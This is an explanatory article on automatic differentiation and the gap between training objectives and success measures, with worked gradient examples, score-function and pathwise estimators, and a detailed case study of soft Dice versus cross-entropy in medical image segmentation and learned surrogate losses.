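# Automatic differentiation and training objectives closer to the measure of success

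## Training objectives, success measures and how automatic differentiation works

Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives of a function written as a computer program. It applies the chain rule to the program's arithmetic and returns derivatives that are exact up to rounding. Engineers have long used it in fluid dynamics, atmospheric science and design optimisation. Machine learning now depends on it because almost every neural network learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters. A training program computes one number that measures how badly the network is doing. It then computes the gradient, a list of derivatives that show how that number would change if each parameter moved a little, and shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the number.

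Without derivatives, an optimiser can only try parameter values and compare the results. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) puts the practical limit of this kind of search at around ten parameters, compared with millions or billions for methods that use the gradient. The limit of ten is a rule of thumb, but it explains why people who train large models want an objective with useful derivatives. Most of the measures they use to judge the finished system don't have useful derivatives, so they usually train it on a different objective.

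### Goal, success measure and training objective

Users of an email spam filter want to read the messages that matter to them and never see fraud or junk. This is the goal, which is what people want from the system in the world. Nobody can observe it directly, so the company collects a few thousand messages, pays people to label them, and counts the share that the filter sorts correctly. This share is the success measure, the number by which people judge a finished system. The filter outputs a probability that a message is spam, and the training program lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label, averaged over the messages. This average is the training objective, the function whose value training lowers or raises. A training objective is called a surrogate when it stands in for a success measure that nobody can optimise directly.

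A surrogate objective and a success measure can rank two filters in opposite orders. Suppose filter A gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 on each of ten messages. It sorts all ten correctly, and its average negative log-probability is 0.60. Filter B gives the correct label 0.95 on nine messages and 0.05 on the tenth. It gets one message wrong, and its average is 0.35. Lower is better, so B does better on the training objective even though A is more accurate. The surrogate gap is the difference between what the training objective and the success measure reward.

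The goal gap is the difference between what the success measure rewards and what people want. Accuracy counts a job offer lost in the spam folder and an advertisement in the inbox as one error each, although no user would consider them equally bad. A filter could even reach 100 per cent accuracy on the company's messages and still serve users badly, because the labellers had a different idea of junk or spammers have since changed their methods. Automatic differentiation can help narrow the surrogate gap, since it lets people train on objectives closer to the measure. It cannot narrow the goal gap, because nobody has a formula for what users want that could be differentiated.

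Textbooks treat this indirectness as normal. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), uses it to distinguish learning from pure optimisation, where minimising the function is the whole aim. In learning, people care about a performance measure P on unseen data, but they reduce a different cost function J "in the hope that doing so will improve" P. J differs from P partly because it is an average over the training examples, which a large model can simply memorise. The functions themselves also differ, because even for a linear classifier, finding the parameters that exactly minimise the expected error rate is typically intractable, with the computation required growing exponentially in the number of input dimensions.

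Training on the surrogate can also work better than training on the measure itself. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on log-likelihood often keeps making fewer errors on new data long after it makes none on the training data, because the objective keeps pushing the classes further apart. An objective that only counted training errors could not improve any further at that point. So moving the objective closer to the measure does not guarantee a better system even by that measure, and practitioners have to check on fresh data. They routinely do this with early stopping, halting training when the measure stops improving on held-out examples, often while the surrogate still has large derivatives. Early stopping is one guard against over-optimisation, which is further training that improves the objective while what it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

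### The chain rule, applied to a program

A numerical program, however long, consists of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, logarithms and sines, and each of these has a known derivative. An automatic differentiation tool treats the program as a graph. Every node is an intermediate result, and every edge runs from a result to an operation that uses it. The chain rule then combines the derivatives of the single steps. If a loss L depends on p, p depends on a, and a depends on w, then

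dL/dw = dL/dp × dp/da × da/dw

A classifier with one parameter can show the procedure. Its prediction is p = sigmoid(w × x), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.5, x is 2, the correct answer is 1, and the training objective is the squared error (p − 1)².

| Quantity | Value | Forward mode: its derivative with respect to w | Reverse mode: derivative of L with respect to it |
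|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.5 | 1 | −0.212 |
| x | 2 | 0 | −0.053 |
| a = w × x | 1 | 2 | −0.106 |
| p = sigmoid(a) | 0.731 | 0.393 | −0.538 |
| e = p − 1 | −0.269 | 0.393 | −0.538 |
| L = e² | 0.072 | −0.212 | 1 |

In forward mode the tool picks one input, here w, and computes each value's derivative with respect to w alongside the value itself. The derivative starts at 1 for w and 0 for x, and the tool runs through the program in the normal order. Multiplying w by x turns the derivative from 1 into 2. The sigmoid has slope p(1 − p) = 0.197 at this point, and multiplying the derivative by that slope gives 0.393. Subtracting 1 leaves the derivative unchanged. Squaring e multiplies it by 2e = −0.538, which gives −0.212.

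In reverse mode, the tool runs the program once, keeps the intermediate values, and then works backward from the end, computing the derivative of the loss with respect to each quantity. It starts with 1 at L, multiplies by 2e to get the derivative for e and p, and multiplies that by the sigmoid's slope to get −0.106 for a. It then multiplies −0.106 by x to get −0.212 for w, and by w to get −0.053 for x. Both modes give the same derivative for w, but the backward pass also gives the derivative for x, which would take a second run in forward mode.

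The loss is thus about 0.072, and its derivative with respect to w is about −0.21. The derivative is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 moves w from 0.5 to 0.71, and the loss drops to 0.038.

Most programs use some quantities more than once. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, trace the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, where x₂ affects y through both the product and the sine. Reverse mode adds the two contributions to the derivative with respect to x₂, 2 from the product and −cos 5 = −0.284 from the sine, to get 1.716. Loops and branches cause no difficulty, because the tool follows only the operations the program carried out on the given inputs.

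### Cost, memory and the older methods

Training a network means differentiating a function with a very large number of inputs, the parameters, and a single output, the loss. Reverse mode is efficient for functions like this. Each step of the program has a matrix of local derivatives, its Jacobian, and the chain rule multiplies these matrices together. Because the loss is one number, starting the multiplication there keeps the running product to a single row instead of a full matrix. The backward pass processes each operation once, using about as much arithmetic as the operation itself took, regardless of the number of parameters.

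Baydin and colleagues cite a bound from Griewank and Walther's 2008 textbook. In reverse mode, the full gradient of a single output takes c times as much computation as the function, where c is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Forward mode takes that much computation for each parameter. For programs that only add and multiply, Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that the smallest program for the gradient is at most five times the size of the smallest program for the function. Baydin and colleagues also compared the time needed to compute a thermodynamic formula with 50 variables and its gradient. The gradient took 1.96 times as long as the formula when computed in reverse mode, 7.69 times in forward mode and 28.63 times by finite differences.

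Finite differences are the simplest alternative. They estimate a derivative by changing one parameter by a small amount h, running the program again, and dividing the change in the output by h. In the one-parameter classifier, h = 0.1 gives a derivative of −0.187 and h = 0.01 gives −0.209, against the exact −0.2115. A smaller h reduces this truncation error, but if h is too small, the computer is subtracting two nearly equal numbers and rounding error dominates. The number of runs is a bigger problem, because one gradient requires one more run than there are parameters. For a model with a billion parameters and a program that runs in one second, that would take more than thirty years. Blondel and Roulet limit finite differences to functions of few variables whose inner workings can't be inspected, and to testing whether a gradient routine is correct.

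Symbolic differentiation, which computer algebra systems such as Mathematica perform, turns a formula into a formula for its derivative. It is exact, but it needs a closed-form expression to start from, which rules out most loops and branches, and the derivative can grow exponentially long. Baydin and colleagues show this growth with the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number l with 4l(1 − l). After three rounds the expression still fits on a line, but its unsimplified derivative is a sum of four long products. Automatic differentiation avoids this growth by applying the differentiation rules one operation at a time and keeping only the numbers.

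Reverse mode is fast but can need a lot of memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate values of the forward pass (the slope of the sigmoid above depends on p), so the tool has to store them, and in the worst case storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. Forward mode can discard each value as soon as the next step has used it. The usual remedy is checkpointing, which stores a few values and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. Blondel and Roulet calculate the trade-off for a chain of K steps. Storing everything takes K memory slots and K − 1 function calls. Storing only the input takes one slot and K(K − 1)/2 calls. Repeatedly halving the chain takes log₂K slots and (K/2)log₂K calls. For a chain of 1,024 steps, the halving scheme needs 10 stored values and 5,120 calls. Full storage needs 1,024 values and 1,023 calls, and storing only the input needs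 more than half a million calls.

### From hand-derived gradients to general tools

The ideas behind automatic differentiation go back to the 1950s. According to Baydin and colleagues, Wengert described forward mode as a general method in 1964, and many writers credit Seppo Linnainmaa with the first published description of reverse mode, in 1970. Speelpenning wrote the first program that automatically applied reverse mode to general-purpose code, in 1980. Meanwhile, neural network researchers independently discovered the same procedure several times and called it backpropagation, which Rumelhart and his colleagues made famous in 1986. Backpropagation is reverse mode applied to a neural network followed by an error function. For a long time, researchers in neural networks and automatic differentiation hardly knew of each other's work.

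Few people in machine learning therefore had a general tool for computing gradients. A researcher with a new model or objective derived the gradient on paper, coded it by hand, and passed it to a standard optimiser. Working this way was slow and invited mistakes. Theano was presented in 2010, autograd and TensorFlow followed in 2015, and PyTorch and JAX were available by 2018. Theano and the early TensorFlow still required users to build the graph in a small special language. Autograd and PyTorch let them write the objective as an ordinary program, with loops and conditions, and computed the gradient from that.

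Automatic differentiation mainly made it easier to try a different training objective. Blondel and Roulet write that people previously had to derive the gradient again by hand each time they changed the function. Now someone who would rather train on a forecast score or the cost of a delivery schedule can write code to compute it and let the tools differentiate that code. But Blondel and Roulet also warn that differentiable programming is more than running automatic differentiation over existing code, and that people have to design their programs with derivatives in mind.

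### Zero gradients from right-or-wrong measures

We can replace the squared error of the one-parameter classifier with a loss that measures what its owner cares about, which is whether the answer is right. The classifier answers 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. With x = 2, p is above 0.5 exactly when w is above 0, so the loss is 0 for every positive w and 1 for every other w. The derivative of this step function is zero everywhere except at w = 0, where the function jumps and has no derivative.

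At w = −0.5 the classifier is wrong. The squared error has a derivative of −0.57 there, so gradient descent raises w. The right-or-wrong loss has a derivative of zero, so gradient descent leaves w unchanged. The tool computes this zero correctly, since a tiny change in w doesn't change the classifier's answer.

Measuring accuracy over a thousand messages replaces one big step with many small ones, but accuracy is still flat between the steps, so more data does not help. The same happens with any measure that counts, sorts, or picks the most probable item, which includes most of the measures people report for classifiers, translations and programs. Goodfellow and colleagues give this as a main reason for using surrogates. Researchers in medical image segmentation replace the count with a smooth version of itself. Another option is to leave the measure unchanged and have the system choose its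 outputs at random.

### Score-function and pathwise gradients

Suppose the classifier no longer applies a threshold. It answers 1 with probability p = 0.731 and 0 otherwise, and it scores 1 point for a right answer. Any single score is still a step, but the expected score is p, which changes smoothly with w and has a derivative of p(1 − p)x = 0.393. In general, let the system draw an output y from a distribution p(y; θ), where θ stands for the parameters, and let f(y) be the score. The quantity to raise is the average

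J(θ) = E[f(y)]

Finding the gradient of such an average is a standard problem in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the main strategies, including the score-function and pathwise gradients.

With two possible outputs one can just add up f(y) times the gradient of p(y; θ) over both. With text this is hopeless, as a sentence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 10⁸⁹ possible forms. The score-function gradient gets around the sum with an identity. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. Putting that into the sum turns it back into an average over the system's own outputs:

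∇J(θ) = E[f(y) × ∇log p(y; θ)]

The score-function estimator is named after ∇log p, which statisticians call the "score function", and not after the score f. To estimate the average, the training program draws some outputs, scores each one, multiplies the score by the gradient of the output's log-probability, and takes the mean. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of log p but does not need to differentiate f, so the score can be a count of errors, a person's verdict, or the result of running a test suite. The method only needs a system that can sample outputs and report how probable they were. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes the method as applicable to continuous and discrete outputs and unbiased under suitable conditions, but notes that its variance can be high.

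The classifier shows where the variance comes from. A right answer contributes 1 × (1 − p)x = 0.538 and a wrong answer contributes 0. The mean is the correct value, 0.393, and single draws have a standard deviation of 0.24. Adding 10 to every score, so that a right answer scores 11 and a wrong one 10, changes neither the task nor the mean. But a right answer now contributes 5.9 and a wrong one −14.6, and the standard deviation rises to 9.1. To reduce the variance, practitioners subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each score before multiplying. Averaging over more samples also helps, but cutting the noise to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

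The pathwise gradient is available when the training program can differentiate all the way through the computation that produces the score. The system's randomness then has to come from outside, as noise ε whose distribution does not depend on θ, and the output has to be a smooth function of the two, y = t(ε; θ). The gradient can move inside the average:

∇J(θ) = E[∇f(t(ε; θ))]

where ∇ is again the gradient in θ. By the chain rule, the term inside is the slope of f at y times the derivative of y in θ. Plain differentiation of a loss, as in the squared-error example, is the case without noise. The requirements are stricter than for the score-function gradient, since f itself must have useful derivatives and the tool needs access to its code. A person's verdict is out, and so is a count.

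A pathwise sample usually carries more information about the gradient than a score-function sample. Let y = θ + ε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let θ = 1 and f(y) = y². The true gradient is 2, and both estimators average to it. A single pathwise sample is 2y, with a variance of 4. A single score-function sample is y² × ε, with a variance of 30, so the score-function estimator needs 7.5 times as many samples for the same precision. A pathwise sample includes the direction in which f rises, whereas the score-function estimator recovers that direction only by comparing the values of f at different outputs. Pathwise estimators often have this advantage when f is smooth, but not always, and in simulators of robots that touch the ground even exact pathwise gradients can be misleading.

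Words and lines of code are discrete, so the output is not a smooth function of the noise. To get a pathwise gradient for text, researchers have to replace the discrete choice with a continuous relaxation, such as a weighted blend of all the words instead of a single word. The resulting gradient is that of the relaxed system. The score-function gradient uses the real outputs and the real score, but estimating it takes many samples.

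## Classification and medical image segmentation: smoothing a count of errors

As a classifier's parameters change, its predicted labels change abruptly, but the probabilities behind them change smoothly. Training can therefore avoid the zero gradient of accuracy, without sampling, by scoring the probabilities instead of the labels. The usual score is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label. Lowering it usually raises accuracy, and statisticians have worked out how reliably it does so for problems with a single yes-or-no answer. Image segmentation is harder, because a network labels thousands of pixels at once and people judge the labels together.

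### What a low surrogate loss guarantees

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved the standard result in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). Suppose every label Y is either +1 or −1. The classifier f gives each input X a score and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The product m = Y × f(X) is the margin, and it is positive when the prediction is right. Accuracy depends only on the sign of m. A surrogate loss φ(m) also depends on its size, and for cross-entropy φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)). For every classifier and every distribution of data,

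ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ Rφ(f) − R\*φ

Here R(f) is the error rate, and R\* is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, which is above zero whenever identical inputs can carry different labels. Rφ(f) is the average surrogate loss, and R\*φ is its lowest possible value. Training reduces the excess surrogate loss on the right-hand side, but people want to reduce the excess error, R(f) − R\*. The function ψ relates the two and depends only on the choice of φ.

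The bound is only useful if φ is "classification-calibrated", meaning that for any group of inputs that look identical to the classifier, the score with the lowest average surrogate loss has the same sign as the majority class. If 70 per cent of the inputs are positive, for example, that score must be positive. When φ meets this condition, as cross-entropy does, pushing the excess surrogate loss to zero also pushes the excess error to zero. Otherwise, no bound of this kind exists.

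Even so, the guarantee can be weak. For cross-entropy, ψ(θ) is slightly more than θ²/2 when θ is small, so an excess cross-entropy of ε allows an excess error of about √(2ε). A classifier within 0.02 of the lowest possible cross-entropy could still have an error rate about 20 percentage points above the lowest possible. To guarantee an error rate within 2 percentage points of the lowest, its cross-entropy would have to be within 0.0002 of the lowest. Bartlett and colleagues proved that some distributions come arbitrarily close to the bound, so it can't be improved in general. A tighter bound holds when few inputs are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

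The theorem also takes its averages over the whole population and lets f be any function, whereas every real training run has a finite sample and a limited set of functions. Suppose that someone can only choose between the two spam filters compared earlier. Filter B has the lower cross-entropy but makes more errors, and collecting more messages of the same kind won't change that. This is consistent with the theorem, since B's cross-entropy is well above the lowest that an unrestricted classifier could reach. The theorem is therefore of little help in choosing among a limited set of models.

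Later work replaces "any function" with a given class H of models, and its guarantees are called H-consistency bounds. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives explicit bounds for linear classifiers and for neural networks with one hidden layer. It also studies the adversarial error rate, which counts an example as wrong if some small change to the input would make the classifier err. It shows that, under mild assumptions, no useful bound exists for convex surrogates that take the worst case over such changes, but it derives bounds for a non-convex surrogate. Networks with one hidden layer are much simpler than those used on medical images, so practitioners still have to compare losses by experiment.

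### From accuracy to overlap

In medical image segmentation, a network marks the pixels of a scan that belong to an organ or a lesion. (In three-dimensional scans the pixels are called voxels.) Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a lesion that fills 1 per cent of the scan lets an empty mask score 99 per cent. Researchers therefore usually report the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the marked area and the area that an expert outlined:

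Dice = 2 × (pixels in both areas) / (pixels marked + pixels in the lesion)

The Dice score is 1 for a perfect mask and 0 for a mask that misses the lesion entirely. It equals the F1 score computed over pixels, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked pixels that belong to the lesion) and recall (the share of lesion pixels that the network marked).

Dice still counts pixels, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The soft Dice score gets a useful gradient by putting the network's probabilities in place of the marks. With pᵢ for the probability at pixel i, and yᵢ equal to 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside,

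S = 2 × Σpᵢyᵢ / (Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ)

The training program minimises 1 − S. If every probability is 0 or 1, S equals the ordinary Dice score. Its derivative with respect to a single probability is

∂S/∂pᵢ = (2yᵢ − S) / (Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ)

Soft Dice treats small lesions very differently from cross-entropy. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, of which 100 belong to the lesion, and an untrained network gives every pixel a probability of 0.1. Cross-entropy pushes each lesion pixel's raw score (the number that goes into the sigmoid) up with a force of 0.9 and each background pixel's score down with a force of 0.1. Together, the 9,900 background pixels outweigh the lesion by 11 to 1, so a network that cannot yet tell lesion from background will first lower all its probabilities towards 1 per cent. Under soft Dice, S is 0.018 at this point, and the push on each lesion pixel is 109 times as strong as the push on each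 background pixel. The lesion as a whole outweighs the background by about 10 per cent, so the same network will first raise all its probabilities.

Training with soft Dice hardly corrects a pixel that the network gets confidently wrong. The chain rule multiplies the loss's derivative by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 for a lesion pixel that the network gives a probability of 0.001. With cross-entropy this slope cancels out, so the gradient at the sigmoid's input has a magnitude of 0.999 for the same pixel, and the network corrects the error quickly.

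Many developers now add the Dice and cross-entropy losses. *Dynamic Prompt Generation for Interactive 3D Medical Image Segmentation Training* (2025) uses Dice to deal with the imbalance between lesion and background, uses cross-entropy for its strong gradients at individual voxels, and gives Dice ten times the weight. *Segmentation of Ischemic Stroke Lesions using Transfer Learning on Multi-sequence MRI* (2025) weights the two equally. *Merging Context Clustering with Visual State Space Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) also adds them, calling them the most fundamental losses in the field. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantitative Measurements from Automated Deep Segmentations* (2025) compared four losses on PSMA PET/CT scans, all with a Dice term.

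### Larger lesions from Dice-trained networks

Doctors often measure the volume of a tumour or stroke lesion by adding up the marked voxels. A mask with the highest expected Dice score can have the wrong volume. For example, a lesion might fill exactly one pixel of a three-pixel image, with the best available evidence giving the pixels probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Pixels marked | Expected accuracy | Expected Dice | Volume (true value: 1) |
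|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| First and second | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2 |
| All three | 0.33 | 0.50 | 3 |

Marking one pixel gives a perfect Dice score with probability 0.4 and zero otherwise, for an average of 0.40. Marking two pixels covers the lesion with probability 0.7 and then scores 2/3, for an average of about 0.47. Marking all three always covers it and scores 2/4, or 0.50. The mask with the highest expected Dice score therefore has three times the true volume, while the mask with the highest expected accuracy is empty.

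A network that minimised cross-entropy perfectly would output 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. These probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the pixels given a probability of 0.3 belong to a lesion, and they add up to the correct volume of 1. A network that maximised soft Dice perfectly would output 1 for all three pixels.

The derivative of S explains why. If the size of the lesion is known and only its location is uncertain, one can replace yᵢ in the formula with the true probability qᵢ. The derivative is then positive whenever qᵢ is above S/2, so the best mask includes every pixel whose probability exceeds half the best attainable score. In the example, that threshold is half of 0.50, or 0.25, and all three pixels exceed it. Since S is never above 1, the threshold is never above 0.5. *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* (2023) proves the related general result that, after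 thresholding, the optimal soft Dice solution always has at least as much volume as the optimal cross-entropy solution.

Bertels, Robben and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias*, tested whether real networks have this problem. They trained the same networks once on cross-entropy and once on soft Dice, for four tasks that differ in how clearly the image shows the correct outline. The outline is fairly certain for a wisdom tooth on an X-ray and for a brain tumour on the same scan the experts used. It is much less certain in the two stroke tasks. One of these required predicting from scans taken before treatment which brain tissue would be dead afterwards, which depends partly on how the treatment goes. Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias*, extended the experiments and also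 reported the volumes of the masks produced by thresholding the cross-entropy networks' outputs at 0.5. The table gives the results for a medium-sized U-Net, a common segmentation network, used in both papers.

| Task | Dice after cross-entropy | Dice after soft Dice | Mean volume error: cross-entropy, probabilities added up | Mean volume error: cross-entropy, cut at 0.5 | Mean volume error: soft Dice |
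|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.763 | 0.826 | −6.8 ml | −14.5 ml | −1.9 ml |
| Stroke core from CT | 0.454 | 0.527 | −0.9 ml | −6.8 ml | +5.4 ml |
| Stroke damage after treatment | 0.177 | 0.343 | −2.9 ml | −23.0 ml | +13.4 ml |

Training on soft Dice gave a better Dice score on every task, including the teeth, where the score rose from 0.924 to 0.932. On both stroke tasks, the models trained this way also overestimated the volume significantly. The uncertainty can also come from the model rather than the image. A simple logistic regression, which can hardly recognise a tumour, overestimated brain tumour volume by 276 ml on average when trained on soft Dice and underestimated it by 3 ml when trained on cross-entropy. A larger U-Net reduced the bias on the post-treatment task to 2.5 ml, which was no longer significant, but still overestimated by 6.5 ml on the CT task.

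The probabilities also got worse. On the post-treatment task, the network trained on soft Dice had a cross-entropy of 0.066, against 0.014 for the one trained on cross-entropy. The soft Dice network's outputs would badly mislead a doctor who read them as probabilities.

These results do not favor cross-entropy for every volume measurement. Its advantage applies to the sum of the probabilities, and the masks cut at 0.5 were too small by up to 23 ml. In the 2022 experiments, errors also varied less between patients after training on soft Dice, so an individual measurement could be closer to the truth even when the average over many patients was too high. Bertels and colleagues recommended in 2019 considering cross-entropy when the volume matters and the uncertainty is high or unknown. In 2022 they suggested checking the volumes after training and recalibrating them if necessary. Soft Dice narrowed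 the surrogate gap, but on the stroke tasks the average volume, which clinicians often want, was less accurate.

The benefit of soft Dice also depends on the task. In the experiments by Bertels and colleagues, it was 0.008 for teeth, 0.063 for brain tumours, and 0.073 and 0.166 for the two stroke tasks. Recent comparisons are also mixed. *CRISP* (2025), a toolkit for electron-microscope images, compared Dice loss with cross-entropy on synthetic images and found almost no difference. Intersection over union, a close relative of the Dice score, was 0.9233 with Dice loss and 0.9229 with cross-entropy. *CASR-Net* (2025), a system that outlines coronary arteries on X-rays, mostly used Dice loss because it had beaten cross-entropy in the first tests. A review, *A Comprehensive Study on Medical Image Segmentation using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), considers Dice loss sufficient when the imbalance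 between lesion and background is mild and reports that people more often combine losses when it is severe.

### Choosing the threshold after training

A developer can also keep cross-entropy as the training objective and change the threshold afterwards, trying a range of thresholds on held-out images and keeping the one with the best Dice score. In the three-pixel example, any threshold below 0.3 turns the cross-entropy network's output into the mask that scores best on Dice, while the unthresholded probabilities still give the correct volume.

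Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, credit Narasimhan and colleagues with showing in 2014 that this method is consistent for measures that, like F1, are not simple averages over examples. This means that with enough data it approaches the best achievable score. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) explains that minimising cross-entropy and then applying a particular threshold gives an optimal soft Dice solution, but the threshold is not known in advance. It cites earlier experiments in which the usual threshold of 0.5 gave worse Dice scores than necessary. With a better threshold, cross-entropy training could match the Dice scores of soft Dice training while remaining more stable.

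Bertels and colleagues cut the cross-entropy masks at 0.5. On the post-treatment stroke task, those masks were 23 ml too small on average, which suggests that the threshold was too high. A lower threshold would probably have closed some of the gap between 0.177 and 0.343, but we can't tell from their experiment how much.

If the network's probabilities are accurate, choosing the threshold after training allows the same network to be used with several measures. A hospital that decides missed lesions are worse than false alarms can also lower the threshold without retraining. Soft Dice should do better when the network is too simple or has too little data to learn accurate probabilities everywhere, because training then concentrates on the errors that affect the overlap.

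A single threshold can also be wrong for some images. Suppose a second three-pixel image has probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Marking only the first pixel gives an expected Dice score of 0.70, and marking the first two gives 0.67. A pixel with a probability of 0.3 should therefore be left out of this mask but included in the mask of the first image, so no single threshold produces the best mask for both. A model trained with soft Dice can learn to treat the two images differently. A program can also do this by computing a separate threshold for each image from its probabilities.

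### Surrogates learned from the measure

Dice has an obvious smooth version, but many measures, such as edit distance, do not. People use edit distance to judge programs that read words in photographs. It counts the letters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the program's answer into the correct word, and the usual algorithm for it has no useful derivatives. Developers normally train these programs on cross-entropy for each character. Patel (2023), in *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions*, points out that two wrong answers can have the same edit distance and very different cross-entropies, and that cross-entropy keeps penalising a correct answer until the network gives its characters probabilities close to 1.

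Since 2019 several groups have trained a second network, called a surrogate, to imitate the measure. The surrogate takes a prediction and the correct answer and outputs a number, and automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of that number with respect to the prediction. In 2019 Grabocka and colleagues trained a surrogate to match the value of the measure as closely as possible and updated it together with the main model, mostly on simple two-class problems. In 2020 Patel and colleagues used a surrogate to further train networks that had already been trained in the usual way. According to Patel's thesis, this reduced the total edit distance on text in photographs by up to 39 per cent, and a surrogate for intersection over union raised the F1 score for finding the text by up to 4.25 per cent.

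A learned surrogate is reliable only on predictions similar to those it was trained on. Patel later filtered out the training examples on which the surrogate was unreliable, which improved total edit distance by an average of 11.2 per cent over the original method.

*Relational Surrogate Loss Learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argued that a loss only has to put predictions in the right order, so that a prediction with a lower loss also has a better score, and that matching the value of the measure is harder than necessary. The method, ReLoss, trains a surrogate loss to maximise Spearman's rank correlation with the measure, which is 100 per cent when the two orders are identical. The surrogate learns from random predictions and from the outputs of partly trained models. ReLoss also penalises gradients that are much larger or smaller than 1, because a surrogate that orders predictions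 correctly can still have gradients that make training unstable.

| Task and measure | Usual loss | Rank correlation of usual loss | Rank correlation of ReLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | Cross-entropy | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| Body pose estimation, share of correct keypoints | Squared error | 46.7% | 86.0% |
| Question answering, F1 | Cross-entropy | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Translation, BLEU (word overlap with a human translation) | Cross-entropy | 70.1% | 75.7% |

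The final systems improved by much less than one might expect from these correlations. For pose estimation, where the usual loss had the weakest correlation, the share of correct keypoints rose from 85.0 to 86.1 per cent with one standard network and from 86.7 to 87.3 per cent with a stronger one. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 76.5 to 76.8 per cent. A fast but relatively weak translation system gained 0.7 to 0.8 BLEU points, and a stronger version gained 0.2 to 0.3.

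Huang and colleagues got these results by adding ReLoss to the usual loss. When they trained on ReLoss alone, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.5 per cent with plain cross-entropy to 75.9 per cent, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, from 94.3 to 93.8 per cent. The networks improved very quickly at first, then slowly, and sometimes got worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that training had reached predictions that ReLoss scored incorrectly. This is over-optimisation, a risk whenever one network's output is used as another's objective. Adding cross-entropy limited the damage because its formula has no such errors.

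Sometimes the developer doesn't know the measure's formula and can only submit predictions and receive a score. *MetricOpt* (2021) addresses this case as well as measures with zero gradients. *Optimizing Black-Box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (Jiang et al., 2020) presents a method that needs less computation than imitating the measure with a network. The method treats the unknown measure as a function of a few ordinary losses, such as the average loss on each class, and estimates how the measure responds to small changes in each loss. Finite differences are practical here because there are so few losses. On classification and ranking problems, the method did about as well as methods that used the formula.

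### Smoothed sorting and ranking measures

Search engines and recommendation systems produce ranked lists, which are judged by measures that depend on the order of the items. Recall@k is the share of all relevant items that appear among the top k. Patel gives the example of a picture search where a small change in the scores swaps two pictures and changes recall@2, while a larger change affects neither the order nor the recall. A standard training loss for picture search changes a lot in the second case and barely in the first. To smooth the measure, one can write an item's rank as 1 plus the number of items with higher scores, and replace each yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid of the score difference divided by a small number τ. For scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the last item has an exact rank of 3 and a smoothed rank of 2.73 if τ is 0.1. Raising its score by a small amount δ lowers the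 smoothed rank by about 2δ. With τ at 0.01, the smoothed rank is almost exactly 3, but the derivative shrinks to about −0.005, so the approximation is better but the gradient is weaker. Another sigmoid can replace the test of whether the rank is within the top k. Patel designed similar smooth sorting and counting operations for recall@k and, with large training batches, reported the best results at the time on several picture-search benchmarks. To make Spearman's correlation differentiable, ReLoss instead uses a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps, and makes each swap partial.

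### When success on one measure carries over to another

Even when developers train a system directly on one measure, people may judge it by another. For example, a company might tune a recommender on stored data using one measure and then look at what users click. Pu and colleagues ask how much a good result on one measure guarantees about another. They define a model's regret as the difference between its score and the best possible score, and calculate the largest regret on measure B compatible with a given regret on measure A.

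High accuracy does not guarantee a good ranking. If two items have a 90 and a 60 per cent chance of being relevant, a classifier with the best possible accuracy labels both as relevant, but it can still give the less likely item the higher score. The regret on the ranking measure can therefore be large even when the regret on accuracy is zero. Pu and colleagues also derive a guarantee in the other direction, from ranking to accuracy, but it seems to assume a correctly placed threshold. Without one, a model can put every item in the right order but score them all above the cut-off, and so label everything as relevant.

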